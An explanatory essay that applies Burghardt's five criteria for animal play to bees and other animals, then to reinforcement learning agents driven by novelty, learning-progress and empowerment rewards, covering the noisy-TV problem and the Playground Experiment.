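# Do Curiosity-Driven and Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Agents Play? Burghardt's Criteria Applied to Machines

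## The five criteria for play in animals

Play is behaviour, familiar in children, dogs and cats, in which an individual runs, wrestles or handles things without gaining food, safety or a mate from it. Biologists have also reported it in reptiles, fish, octopuses and insects. Whether a machine could play is a newer question. If a robot with no task pushes a ball around a laboratory floor, is it playing? Seeming to have fun is a poor guide, because a robot's builder decides how it looks. The question matters most for artificial agents that learn: programs rewarded for finding something new, agents that practise in games against opponents that keep improving, and language models left running without instructions.

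Researchers who study animal behaviour have met much the same difficulty with turtles and wasps. They usually deal with it by applying five criteria that Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist at the University of Tennessee, set out in his 2005 book *The Genesis of Animal Play*.

### Why resemblance to human fun was not enough

Burghardt (2010) recounts in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* that some early nineteenth-century authorities reported play in crabs, ants and fish, and that Darwin wrote favourably of play in ants. These reports were anecdotes from before film. By the 1920s scientists had largely confined play to humans and to mammals they considered intelligent, and many authorities still doubted that birds played as late as the 1980s. When Burghardt reviewed the literature, he found no clear way to tell play from other behaviour. The existing definitions were vague, covered only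 some kinds of play, or relied on likeness to people. He argued that we recognise play in a dog or a monkey because the animal acts and seems to feel as we do when we play, which is little help in deciding whether a frog is playing.

It can also lead observers astray. Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, describe immature cockroaches that spar with the movements of serious fighting, apparently for its own sake and without the usual results of aggression. Biologists did not count this as play, though nearly everyone would if two puppies did it. Some researchers took the rough-and-tumble of juvenile laboratory rats for immature aggression until the neurobiological evidence against them became overwhelming. In the Psychonomic Society's *Merging multiple shades of play in multiple ways*, Burghardt recalls showing a conference audience a video of a cat and a turtle playing tag around a pole.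 Someone immediately objected that the cat was certainly playing but the turtle was not, because the cat was visibly enjoying itself.

Burghardt once doubted that reptiles play. He had studied young reptiles for years without seeing anything he would call play, but changed his mind when he saw Pigface, a Nile softshell turtle at the National Zoo in Washington, bat a basketball around, according to *UT professor defines play, discovers even turtles need recess* (2010).

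### The criteria one by one

The first criterion is that the behaviour is "not fully functional in the form or context in which it is expressed". This means that some element of it, or the thing the animal directs it at, contributes nothing to current survival. A captive young Komodo dragon met this criterion when it grabbed and shook old shoes and soft-drink cans, as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them. A bumblebee that rolls a ball because experimenters have taught it to expect a reward does not meet the criterion, even if its movements look the same as those of a bee that gets no reward. Young female wasps have brief play fights some months before they compete in earnest for territories. Even if these bouts make them better fighters later, they still qualify, because the criterion concerns what the behaviour does for the animal now.

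Play must also be "spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing, or autotelic" (done for its own sake). A behavior needs only one of these properties to meet the criterion. Play in rats qualifies as rewarding because experiments have shown that rats learn to prefer a place where they have played with another rat, as Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) note in *Do bumble bees play?*. A cat that runs only because another cat is chasing it does not meet the criterion, whether or not its pursuer is playing. Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues (2021) use this case in *Are These Cats Playing?* to warn against giving a whole encounter a single label.

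The next criterion is that the behaviour must differ from its serious, functional form, such as real fighting or hunting. Burghardt says the playful version may be "incomplete (generally through inhibited or dropped final elements), exaggerated, awkward, or precocious", or the animal may change the form, order or target of its movements. Juvenile rats that play-fight, for example, go for the nape of the neck, which adults target before mating, and they swap the roles of attacker and defender. The criterion is harder to apply to a cat that pats at a large live rat and springs back. Its movements look playfully exaggerated, but Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues report an old argument that the cat is really hunting and holds back because the rat might bite. If so, the odd movements protect the cat, and the behaviour does not meet the criterion.

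Repetition without stereotypy means that the animal performs the behaviour repeatedly during at least part of its life, but not in exactly the same way each time. A single chance movement does not count. The turtle with the basketball meets this criterion, having kept at it for many years. A captive bear that paces its cage does not, since it may take the same number of steps and put its feet down in the same places each time.

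The last criterion is that the behaviour begins when the animal is in what ethologists call a relaxed field. The animal has enough to eat, is healthy, and is under no acute or chronic stress from causes such as predators, bad weather or an unstable social group. It also has no strong competing drive, such as to forage or mate. Mild stress is allowed, and Burghardt notes that boredom or lack of company may even encourage play. Japanese macaques that handle stones for no evident purpose do so less, or stop for a while, after a medical examination, in cold weather or when other members of the troop attack them, as one would expect of play. Hungry cats, by contrast, take up large toys that they otherwise ignore, which suggests that the hunting system is active.

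All five criteria must hold, each in at least one respect, before an observer can confidently call something play. In logical terms the test is an "and" of several "ors". Within a criterion any one alternative will do, so nobody has to prove that a turtle enjoys its ball if the turtle goes to it spontaneously. Between criteria there is no trading, and a behaviour that is plainly voluntary and varied but feeds the animal is out. Burghardt's one-sentence summary is that play is repeated behaviour, incompletely functional in its context or at the player's age, which an animal or person begins voluntarily in a relaxed or low-stress setting. He leaves fun and excitement out of the sentence because they are hard to establish in animals unlike ourselves. (What play might reveal about pleasure is a separate matter.)

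Burghardt's criteria are broad enough that, by his own account, they include gourmet cooking, doodling and an infant learning to walk. Learning to walk is a useful check on the intuition that play has no later benefit, since few activities are more useful later in life.

### Bumblebees and wooden balls

The most thorough application of the criteria to an insect is a study of bumblebees by Galpayage Dona and colleagues. Their laboratory at Queen Mary University of London had trained bees to roll balls for a reward. Between experiments, the team left balls in the tunnel joining the hive to the food and noticed that bees often climbed onto the balls and rolled them, although they had room to walk past. The team then designed three experiments to find out whether this was play.

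In the main experiment, 45 bees from one colony, 28 females and 17 males, could leave the nest for three hours a day over 18 days. An unobstructed path led them to a feeding area with unlimited sugar solution and pollen. On one side of the path were nine wooden balls, 15 millimetres across, that could roll, and on the other were nine identical balls stuck to the floor. A bee counted as rolling a ball only if it approached the ball head-on, got on top of it, and turned it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds while keeping hold. This definition was meant to exclude bees that just bumped into a ball on their way past.

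The team recorded 910 rolls. Every bee rolled a ball at least once, and one did so 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two side areas about equally often, 118 times for the loose balls and 99 for the fixed ones. Afterwards, they entered the loose-ball area 1,467 times and the fixed-ball area 952 times. The fixed balls had the same size and colours, so something about being able to move a ball seems to have drawn the bees back.

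Ball rolling in bumblebees is a strong case for incomplete function, mainly because the researchers could test each rival explanation against what the bees did. The bees didn't seem to be looking for food, since the balls never yielded any and bees normally abandon empty flowers. No bee bit a ball or extended its proboscis, the tubular mouthpart it feeds with. Rolling also peaked in bees three to seven days old and then declined, while the females' foraging kept rising with age. Nor did the bees seem to be clearing clutter. Bumblebees do carry debris and corpses out of the nest, but these balls lay well outside it, and the bees rolled them in all directions, sometimes onto the path they would have been clearing. The rolling didn't look like mating behavior either. Males touched the loose balls 528 times, including 330 rolls, and never everted their genitalia. The team saw 16 mating attempts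 in the whole experiment, all of them with female bees.

Part of the evidence that rolling is voluntary and rewarding is that the clear path let any bee avoid the balls altogether. The rest comes from a separate experiment on place preference. For two days, 42 female bees from four colonies reached their food through a coloured chamber, which the experimenters switched between blue and yellow every 20 minutes. The chamber held balls only when it was yellow for half the bees, and only when it was blue for the other half. Each bee then chose between an empty blue chamber and an empty yellow one. The bees generally preferred yellow, but their choices shifted towards the colour that had been paired with the balls (p = 0.026).

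That result is respectable but not overwhelming. The experiment compared a chamber containing balls with an empty one, so a preference for cluttered chambers would produce the same shift. The fixed balls in the main experiment partly address this problem. Not all insects prefer objects that move, however. *Object learning* (Huetteroth, 2025) discusses work in which fruit flies learned to prefer immobile balls.

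The evidence that ball rolling differs from serious behaviour is mostly that features of serious behaviour were missing. A bee wrapped around a ball looks a little like a bee mating or stinging, but the researchers saw no stinging, defensive buzzing or attempts to copulate. Bees also do not turn objects over when they handle flowers. The researchers noted that bees get faster at handling flowers with experience, as one would expect of an action with a goal, but did not get faster at rolling balls. If anything, the trend ran the other way (r = −0.39, p = 0.06).

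Repetition and variation were easy to show. Single rolls lasted between 0.4 and 31 seconds and covered 2 to 601 millimetres, varying widely even within the same bee. As evidence that the bees were relaxed, the team relied mainly on good care. The bees always had food, were not handled during the experiment and were not isolated. The team saw no lethargy or alarm behaviour, but they did not measure stress directly, and they concede that the bees may have rolled balls for lack of outdoor stimulation. Burghardt's wording permits that, since boredom counts as mild stress.

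To test whether rolling peaked early only because balls were new to young bees, the team gave balls for the first time to 13 bees at most three days old and 33 at least ten days old. The young bees averaged 11 rolls and the older ones 4. Play rises and falls similarly in many young mammals as they grow up, so the result strengthens the comparison with them, though it doesn't bear directly on any of the five criteria.

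### Octopuses, flies and fish

Other recent studies offer thinner evidence. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) describes nine wild-caught octopuses that were offered shrimp in a test tube with a screw cap. Three learned to unscrew the cap. Only those three ever had a loose cap in the tank, and all three played with it. The octopus let the cap float up into the current, caught it as it drifted past, drew it in and let it go again. The researchers counted a bout as play only if it had more than five of these cycles in a row.

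Repetition is the hardest criterion to establish here. The cameras ran day and night for months, yet the paper reports only eight bouts, with five by one animal, two by another and one by the third. Each bout contains plenty of repetition, but a single bout is weak evidence that an animal returns to an activity. Incomplete function is also open to doubt, because these octopuses had learned that handling the cap led to shrimp. In favour of the play interpretation, the animals ate before turning to the cap, and none of them played with the tube, which floated in much the same way.

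The difficulty with fruit flies was showing that they had chosen anything. Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, gave flies a carousel. According to Northumbria University's *Flies can choose to play, reveals new study* (2025), the researchers kept 95 flies, each alone under a low glass dome with food, water and a constantly spinning disk, and another 95 with a stationary disk. Cameras filmed them for 3 to 14 days. Many flies avoided the spinning disk, while others returned to it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. When the researchers spun two disks alternately, some flies moved to whichever was spinning.

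Flies could have ended up on the turntable by accident, so the team separated deliberate entries, in which the fly walked on, from uncoordinated jumps. The accidental visits were mainly by flies that otherwise kept away, which is good evidence that the other flies chose to get on.

The carousel does not easily meet a different criterion, Burghardt's requirement that play be a modified form of something the species does in earnest. A fly that lets a disk carry it round is hardly doing anything, so there is no obvious serious action to compare it with. Triphan and colleagues use a looser requirement, that the behaviour be "non-ethotypical", or roughly, outside what is normal for the species.

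Eisenbeiser, Serbe-Kamp and colleagues (2022) could not show that aquarium fish met the same criterion. For *Gills Just Want to Have Fun*, they shone laser pointers into the tanks of 66 species and got some response from 58 of them. They thought the fish met the other four criteria reasonably well. But a fish that lunges at a red dot may be attacking an intruder or trying to catch food, and they could not show that its chase differed from these behaviors in more than motive. They called the chasing "play-like", noted that the fish might instead be investigating something new, and proposed giving them an underwater button to switch on the laser themselves.

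### Objections and rewordings

Play researchers mostly accept the criteria, and their complaints are largely about applying them. Pellis and Pellis find two of the criteria hard to apply. Incomplete function is difficult because adults of some species also play, and adult play can bring the players immediate benefits. It is unclear how small a benefit must be for the behaviour to count as incompletely functional. The relaxed state is difficult because play can itself reduce stress, and moderate stress sometimes prompts play. They think both problems can be solved, but only with detailed knowledge of the species in question. They also stress that animals meet the criteria by degrees. One species may barely meet all five while another meets each by a wide margin, and a yes-or-no judgement hides the difference.

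A more basic complaint is that researchers define play by what it is not. *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* (2024) repeats this complaint about social play, which uses movements from aggression and affection. The complaint is partly justified. Most of the work in the bee study went into showing that rolling was not foraging, tidying, mating or a symptom of stress, and a behaviour could pass all those tests and still have a function nobody had thought of.

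Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues go further. They find the criteria hard to confirm by watching animals in the field, especially cats, and propose starting from each animal's emotional state and goal. "Play" then becomes a hypothesis about what motivates the animal, which an observer tests against what came before the behaviour, what followed it and what signals the animal gave. This suits cats, whose signals people know fairly well, but it gives up the main advantage of Burghardt's approach, which is that researchers can apply it to a creature whose emotions are unknown or may not exist.

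Burghardt has said that the criteria have changed slightly since 2005, and that they cannot be very precise because play is such a mixed class of phenomena. He would now like closer descriptions of particular kinds of play. The short definition is also quoted in several wordings that are not equivalent. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, quotes a version that refers to "seemingly non-functional" behaviour and a "relaxed, unstimulating, or low stress setting" but omits "voluntarily". *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (2025) describes play as "self-rewarding" and as "most commonly" performed in a relaxed setting, which makes the relaxed setting typical rather than required. These differences hardly matter for a bee, but they could decide whether a machine counts as playing, since whether its behaviour is "voluntary" and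 whether it is "self-rewarding" may be questions with quite different answers. In *Animal play and evolution* (2024), Burghardt, Pellis and colleagues still call play enigmatic and list seven areas that need research.

### Reinforcement learning

Psychologists once explained most learned behaviour by outside reinforcement such as food, but play was hard to explain this way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some were suggesting by 1950 that exploratory play comes from its own drive, like hunger or thirst. Engineers who build learning machines use related terms but give some of them different meanings.

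Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns to make choices by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. For the robot with the ball, the state might be the positions of its arm and the ball. The agent picks an action, such as moving the arm slightly left. The world then moves to a new state, and a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward. If the designers want the ball in a goal, they might set the reward at 1 when the ball goes in and 0 at every other step. A reward for results in a task the designers have chosen is called extrinsic.

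The agent's objective is the total of its rewards over time, known as the return. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a goal on the next step adds 1 to the return, while a goal ten steps later adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Because the return includes later rewards, an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the best one available, such as walking round to the far side of the ball when that may be the only way to a goal.

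The agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that produce more or less random movement. The agent acts, the computer records the rewards, and a learning algorithm changes the weights so that actions that led to a higher return than expected become more probable. After many thousands or millions of rounds, the agent moves competently.

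Reward therefore shapes the robot's behavior during training. Once the engineers are satisfied, they commonly freeze the weights and run the policy, which then maps states to actions without learning further. They can then switch off the reward function without changing what the robot does, unless its designers have included the reward in the state or arranged for learning to continue.

Biologists and engineers use "reward" differently here. Galpayage Dona and colleagues inferred from the bees' later choices that rolling was rewarding. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number set by a rule the designers wrote, and someone can read that rule in the code without watching the agent. Suppose the engineers train the robot to put the ball in the goal, freeze its policy and take the goal away. The robot may well keep pushing the ball towards where the goal used to be, even though it receives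 no reward and is no longer learning. A visitor who came in then would see a robot pushing a ball about with no apparent task.

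## Rewards for novelty, learning progress and empowerment

The robot that kept pushing its ball after the goal was gone was repeating something it had learned for an extrinsic reward. A robot can also learn to push a ball without being set a task, if its designers compute the reward from the robot's own experience, which researchers call an intrinsic reward. The learning algorithm still changes the weights to raise the return, and only the reward function differs. The reward might depend on how often the robot has been in its current state, rather than on whether the ball is in the goal.

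Engineers turned to intrinsic rewards mainly for a practical reason. Reinforcement learning works well when an agent can stumble on rewards by acting at random and tends to fail when rewards are rare, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and may take hundreds of steps between one reward and the next. A common remedy is to add an intrinsic bonus i to the extrinsic reward e at each step:

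r = e + i

Without e, the agent has no task, and the bonus i alone shapes what it learns to do. Designers have tried many versions of i, including a reward for arranging objects in regular patterns, but the best known are rewards for novelty, learning progress and empowerment.

### Novelty

The simplest novelty bonus counts visits. If the agent has been in state s a total of n(s) times, the bonus is

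i = 1/√n(s)

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Training therefore favours actions that lead to rarely visited states. As the agent visits those states more often, their bonus shrinks too, so over time it spreads its visits across every state it can reach. A task reward, by contrast, normally stays the same however often the agent collects it.

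Counting only works when states recur. A game screen has so many pixels that the agent may never see the same image twice, and then every state counts as new. Pseudo-counts address this by estimating how familiar a state is from how often the agent has seen similar ones. Prediction error can also serve as a rough measure of how unfamiliar a state is, because neural networks tend to make smaller errors on examples like those they have trained on.

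In a common version, a network predicts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The agent's reward is the error in that prediction. The network then trains on the new example, so a similar event usually earns less reward next time.

Predicting every pixel is hard, though, and much of the picture may have nothing to do with the agent. Deepak Pathak and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by making the prediction in a learned feature space. They trained a network to work out, from the observations before and after a step, which action the agent had taken. To do this, the network has to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the aim is for the features to hold only information about things the agent can affect. If the agent turns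 left, the walls shift across its view, which helps to identify the action. Clouds drifting past a window do not help, so the features can leave them out. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted features φ̂ and the actual features φ:

i = ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Agents rewarded only for prediction error can learn fairly skilled behaviour. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents this way, and they learned to play many Atari games without being rewarded for the score. In a simulated robotics environment, one agent developed what the paper describes as juggling-like behaviour. Two agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep rallies going, with no reward for winning a point.

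Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation, does not predict the future at all. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network trains to produce the same list. The bonus is the squared difference between the predictor's output f̂ and the target's output f:

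i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The predictor should match the target closely on familiar observations and poorly on unfamiliar ones. To check this, the team trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received this bonus and no game score consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. They also scored points by collecting keys, which they needed to open doors to new rooms. In the best setting, four of five training runs reached a top score of 6,700, above the human average of 4,753. Scores later fell because the bonus for handling the same objects shrank with repetition. Agents explored most when the return continued past "game over", so that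 losing the game meant only spending time to get back to unfamiliar rooms.

Burda and colleagues also noticed that agents trained on the bonus and the score together often went on interacting with dangerous objects after collecting every reward they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The team called this "dancing with skulls". Agents may do this because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in their experience, which would keep the bonus for those states high.

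After enough training, the predictor matches the target almost everywhere, and little of the bonus remains. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of the method's two serious drawbacks.

### Why a noisy screen traps the agent

Prediction error can also stay high in familiar surroundings because the outcome is random, the network lacks the information or capacity to predict it, or training fails to find a good predictor.

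Randomness is the simplest case to work through. Suppose a room contains a television showing static, and each of its 200 pixels is black (0) or white (1) by the toss of a fair coin at every step. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which is off by 0.5 every time. The distance between the predicted picture and the actual one is then

√(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07

and no amount of training will reduce it. Elsewhere in the room, the errors shrink as the network learns. Sooner or later the screen offers the largest reward available, and an agent that maximizes prediction error will learn to stay in front of it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

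The noise can come from sources other than a screen, including deterministic events that are too hard to predict. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give the example of a robot that keeps running fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall.

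The problem also occurs in ordinary video games. Burda and colleagues trained a comparison agent whose bonus was its error in predicting the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set to occasionally repeat the previous action at random, so when the agent stood close to the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It finished with an average score of 400, against 8,152 for random network distillation, although both agents were rewarded for the game score as well as their bonus.

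*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* turned the thought experiment into a real one by putting a noisy television in a maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently. The study tested two methods, including Pathak's. His learned features can ignore static that the agent has no influence over, because such static doesn't help predict which action the agent took. With a remote control, what appears on the screen depends partly on the agent's actions, so this protection fails.

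In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents in a three-dimensional maze could choose to watch a noisy television at any time, and random network distillation gave its highest rewards for watching. In theory, the method should handle noise better, because its target network always gives the same output for the same image, which leaves nothing random to predict. A likely reason for the high rewards is that static keeps producing images on which the predictor has never trained, and the bonus counts these as novel. Only a modified version of the method did better in the maze than an agent with no intrinsic reward.

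### Learning progress

A different solution is to reward the fall in the error instead of the error itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both rewards in 1991. In its simplest form, the second one is

learning progress = mean error a while ago − mean error recently

A hypothetical robot has a lamp, a screen showing static and a ball within reach. It can already predict exactly what the lamp's switch does. It predicts the ball's behavior badly, but its predictions are improving. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

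| Object | Mean error a while ago | Mean error recently | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Screen (random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ball (learnable) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error goes to the screen and stays there, while one rewarded for learning progress goes to the ball, the only object that gives it any reward. Once the error for the ball has dropped to 0.03 and stopped falling, the ball gives no more reward than the lamp, and the robot does best to try something else it can learn. If its predictions get worse, the reward is negative.

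*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests both of Schmidhuber's rewards on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In half of the cells, the agent sees a pattern of 200 pixels that it can learn to predict. In the other half, the pixels change at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the learnable half was 7.11 with the first reward and 2.94 with the second. An agent that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07, so the agent with the first reward had apparently learned almost nothing about the learnable half.

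In practice, the hard part is deciding which errors to compare. A robot that stops trying to grip a toy, which it predicts badly, and looks at a blank wall, which it predicts well, will see its average error drop sharply without having learned anything, so it could earn reward just by switching activities. Oudeyer and colleagues avoided this by comparing errors only within the same kind of situation. Their program stores each experience in a group and splits any group that grows too large, so that the outcomes within each half are as similar as possible. Each group, or region, has its own predictor and list of past errors. Before acting, the robot considers a set of possible actions, estimates the learning progress each would bring from the recent trend in errors in its region, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. For simplicity, the robots looked only one step ahead instead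 of maximizing a long-run return.

The team first tried this on a simulated robot that could make sounds in three frequency ranges. The effects were easy to predict in one range, unlearnable in another, and predictable with practice in the third. The robot started with the easy range, switched to the third after about 3,000 actions, and then spent 85% of its time there. Across 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the effects in the third range about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random.

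### The Playground Experiment

The team then placed a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys around it, including one it could bite and one it could bash. The dog could not walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite. Each action consisted of up to five numbers: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of the bash, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether the dog saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

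At the start, the robot had no information about how its actions affected its sensors. It had to learn, for instance, that biting fills the mouth only when a toy is in front of it, and that it can detect a toy swinging only if it looks at the toy while bashing it. Random movements rarely affected the mouth or swing sensors. A run took most of a day. Each action took about a second, and the robot waited for the toys to come to rest before choosing the next one.

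In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began by doing everything about equally often. It then stopped biting and bashing, and just moved its head around. Next it went through a period of biting in all directions, whether or not a toy was there, and a period of bashing in the same undirected way. After that it concentrated on looking around one of the toys, so that the toy kept leaving and re-entering its view. It started biting the right toy only after this stage, and often succeeded. Later it began bashing the other toy while looking at it.

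To find out how typical this was, the team recorded several thousand actions, used them to build a simulation of the play mat, and ran the experiment 200 times. The robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and one of regular successful bashing in 78% of them. In 34% of the runs it followed the full order, in which looking around came first and undirected biting and bashing each came before the well-aimed version. In one of the atypical runs, the robot focused on bashing before biting. The team compares this mixture of regularity and variation with that seen in infants, most of whom sit before they crawl, while some do the reverse.

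Looking involves two parameters, biting three and bashing four, so the robot mostly took up its activities in order of how many parameters it had to learn to control. The designers supplied the biting and bashing movements, but no reward for biting or bashing a toy and no schedule for when to practise.

Later robots in this line of work pick their own goals. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot surrounded by objects, some of which it could not control. It set itself goals such as moving its hand or a joystick in a certain direction, and practised those on which it was improving fastest. Learning to move its hand led it to the joystick, which controlled a toy crane, and within a few hours it was using the crane to push a ball it could not reach. A robot rewarded only for moving the ball would have had to discover this whole sequence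 by chance, which would have taken far too long.

### An agent that "learned to play"

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that infants are experts at playing. The agent was a sphere with a camera, in a simulated room ten metres square that held one or two objects such as cones or cylinders. It could roll, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres.

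The agent had two networks. The world-model estimated which action had produced what the agent observed. The self-model predicted how large the world-model's errors would be over the next several steps for each action the agent might take. The agent favoured actions with large expected errors. This again rewards prediction error, but the agent estimates the error in advance and can steer towards it. "Self-aware" in the title refers only to the self-model.

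At first, the agent mostly moved itself around and rarely touched anything. Once the world-model could predict the effects of the agent's own movement, the agent turned to the objects, where prediction errors were larger. When the room held one object, it was eventually in view and within reach in about 60% of frames, compared with under 1% for an agent that trained the same world-model but acted at random. With two objects, the agent later gathered both and interacted with them together. It did this reliably only when the self-model looked 40 steps ahead, and never when it looked five steps ahead.

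Haber and colleagues call any moment when an object is in view and within two metres a "play state". The 60% therefore measures how much time the agent spent near an object it could act on, but does not show what the agent was doing there. With practice, the world-model became better at inferring forces on objects, and its visual features became more useful for telling the 16 shapes apart. A simple classifier using these features was right 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% using features from the randomly acting agent.

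The noisy-screen problem remained. When the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object does not move however hard it pushes, so the world-model cannot recover the force from the observations. An agent that seeks out errors could get stuck repeating this action. The researchers also tried predicting in Pathak's feature space, but could not tell whether this fully solved the problem, and the agent that used it never reached the two-object stage. They suggest learning progress as one possible improvement.

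### Empowerment

Empowerment is not about novelty or learning. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it will sense next. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, define the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), with the maximum taken over p(a)

Here A is an action, or more generally a sequence of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. p(a) is a probability distribution over the agent's actions. The mutual information I is how much someone who saw only the resulting state would learn about which action the agent had taken. Empowerment is the largest value of I that any choice of p(a) can give, so it describes what the agent could do from a state, regardless of what it actually does there.

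It helps to split the mutual information into two parts:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many outcomes are possible. The second is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known, which is zero if every action has a definite result. High empowerment therefore requires a variety of outcomes and control over them, as *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) puts it.

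Suppose an agent in a walled grid of five by five cells can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, at each step. From the middle cell, the five actions lead to five different cells. Each action has only one possible result, so the second term is zero, and the first term is largest when all five outcomes are equally likely. The empowerment is therefore log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was, just as staying does. Only three outcomes are possible, so the empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The gap is wider for sequences of two actions. The agent can reach 13 cells from the middle and six from a corner, which gives 3.70 and 2.58 bits.

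This measure does not reward noise. If a gust of wind threw the agent into a random cell whatever it did, the outcomes would vary, but knowing the action would not help predict them. The two terms would then be equal, and empowerment would be zero. A screen of static that the agent cannot influence has no value for the same reason.

An agent rewarded for empowerment will go to the middle of the grid and may stay there, because standing still keeps all five options available and earns 2.32 bits at every step. A novelty bonus or a reward for learning progress falls as the agent gets to know the grid, but the empowerment reward does not, so the agent has no incentive to leave.

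Some versions of empowerment avoid this. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) distinguishes between an agent that aims to "have many options" and one that aims to "use many options". The second version calculates the mutual information from the actions the agent actually takes, without taking the maximum. An agent that always stands still then scores zero, because someone who knows it never moves learns nothing from seeing where it ends up. To score well in the middle of the grid, the agent has to keep using different moves.

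### How the rewards compare

Matusch and colleagues studied which intrinsic rewards correlate with humanlike behaviour. They collected 2.1 billion steps of behaviour from seven kinds of agent (five in Minecraft) across three Atari games and Minecraft, including one agent that acted at random and one that did nothing. They then scored this recorded behaviour on three measures, rather than training new agents for each reward. Input entropy is high when an agent's visits are spread evenly over many different images, so it is close to novelty. Information gain is the amount the agent has learned about the rules of its world, which is close in spirit to learning progress. The third measure was empowerment, in the version that counts the options an agent has used.

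To measure similarity to humans, they reduced every image to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and calculated how far the images an agent had seen overlapped with those human players had seen. This similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with input entropy, 0.79 with information gain, 0.66 with empowerment and 0.67 with the game's own reward. So seeing a wide range of things predicted an agent's similarity to people better than scoring well did, while empowerment predicted it no better than the score.

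I would not read much into the size of these correlations. -- 

Even the most humanlike agents shared only about 3.5% of the combined images with people in Breakout, and about 0.004% in Minecraft. Sharing images is also weak evidence of what an agent did with what it saw. The authors note that the human recordings were fairly few and that nobody knows what instructions the players had received.

Lidayan and colleagues let adults and children play Crafter, a simple game in the style of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them an objective or showing a score. The researchers measured exploration success by the number of different achievements a player unlocked. More successful players also had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain was not linked to exploration success. The researchers suggest this is because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action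 everywhere, even though most of those actions have no effect.

This need not conflict with the earlier result, in which information gain did better than empowerment, because Matusch and colleagues compared agents by how closely they resembled people, while Lidayan and colleagues compared people by how well they explored. Lidayan and colleagues also found that entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment kept rising steadily. Novelty may therefore be more useful early in exploration and control later on. Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure.

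*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combines empowerment with information gain, either by adding the two rewards or by multiplying them. It does this because an agent needs a model of what its actions do before it can calculate its empowerment, and information gain rewards the agent for improving that model. The paper uses information gain instead of novelty partly because information gain had led to more thorough exploration in its experiments.

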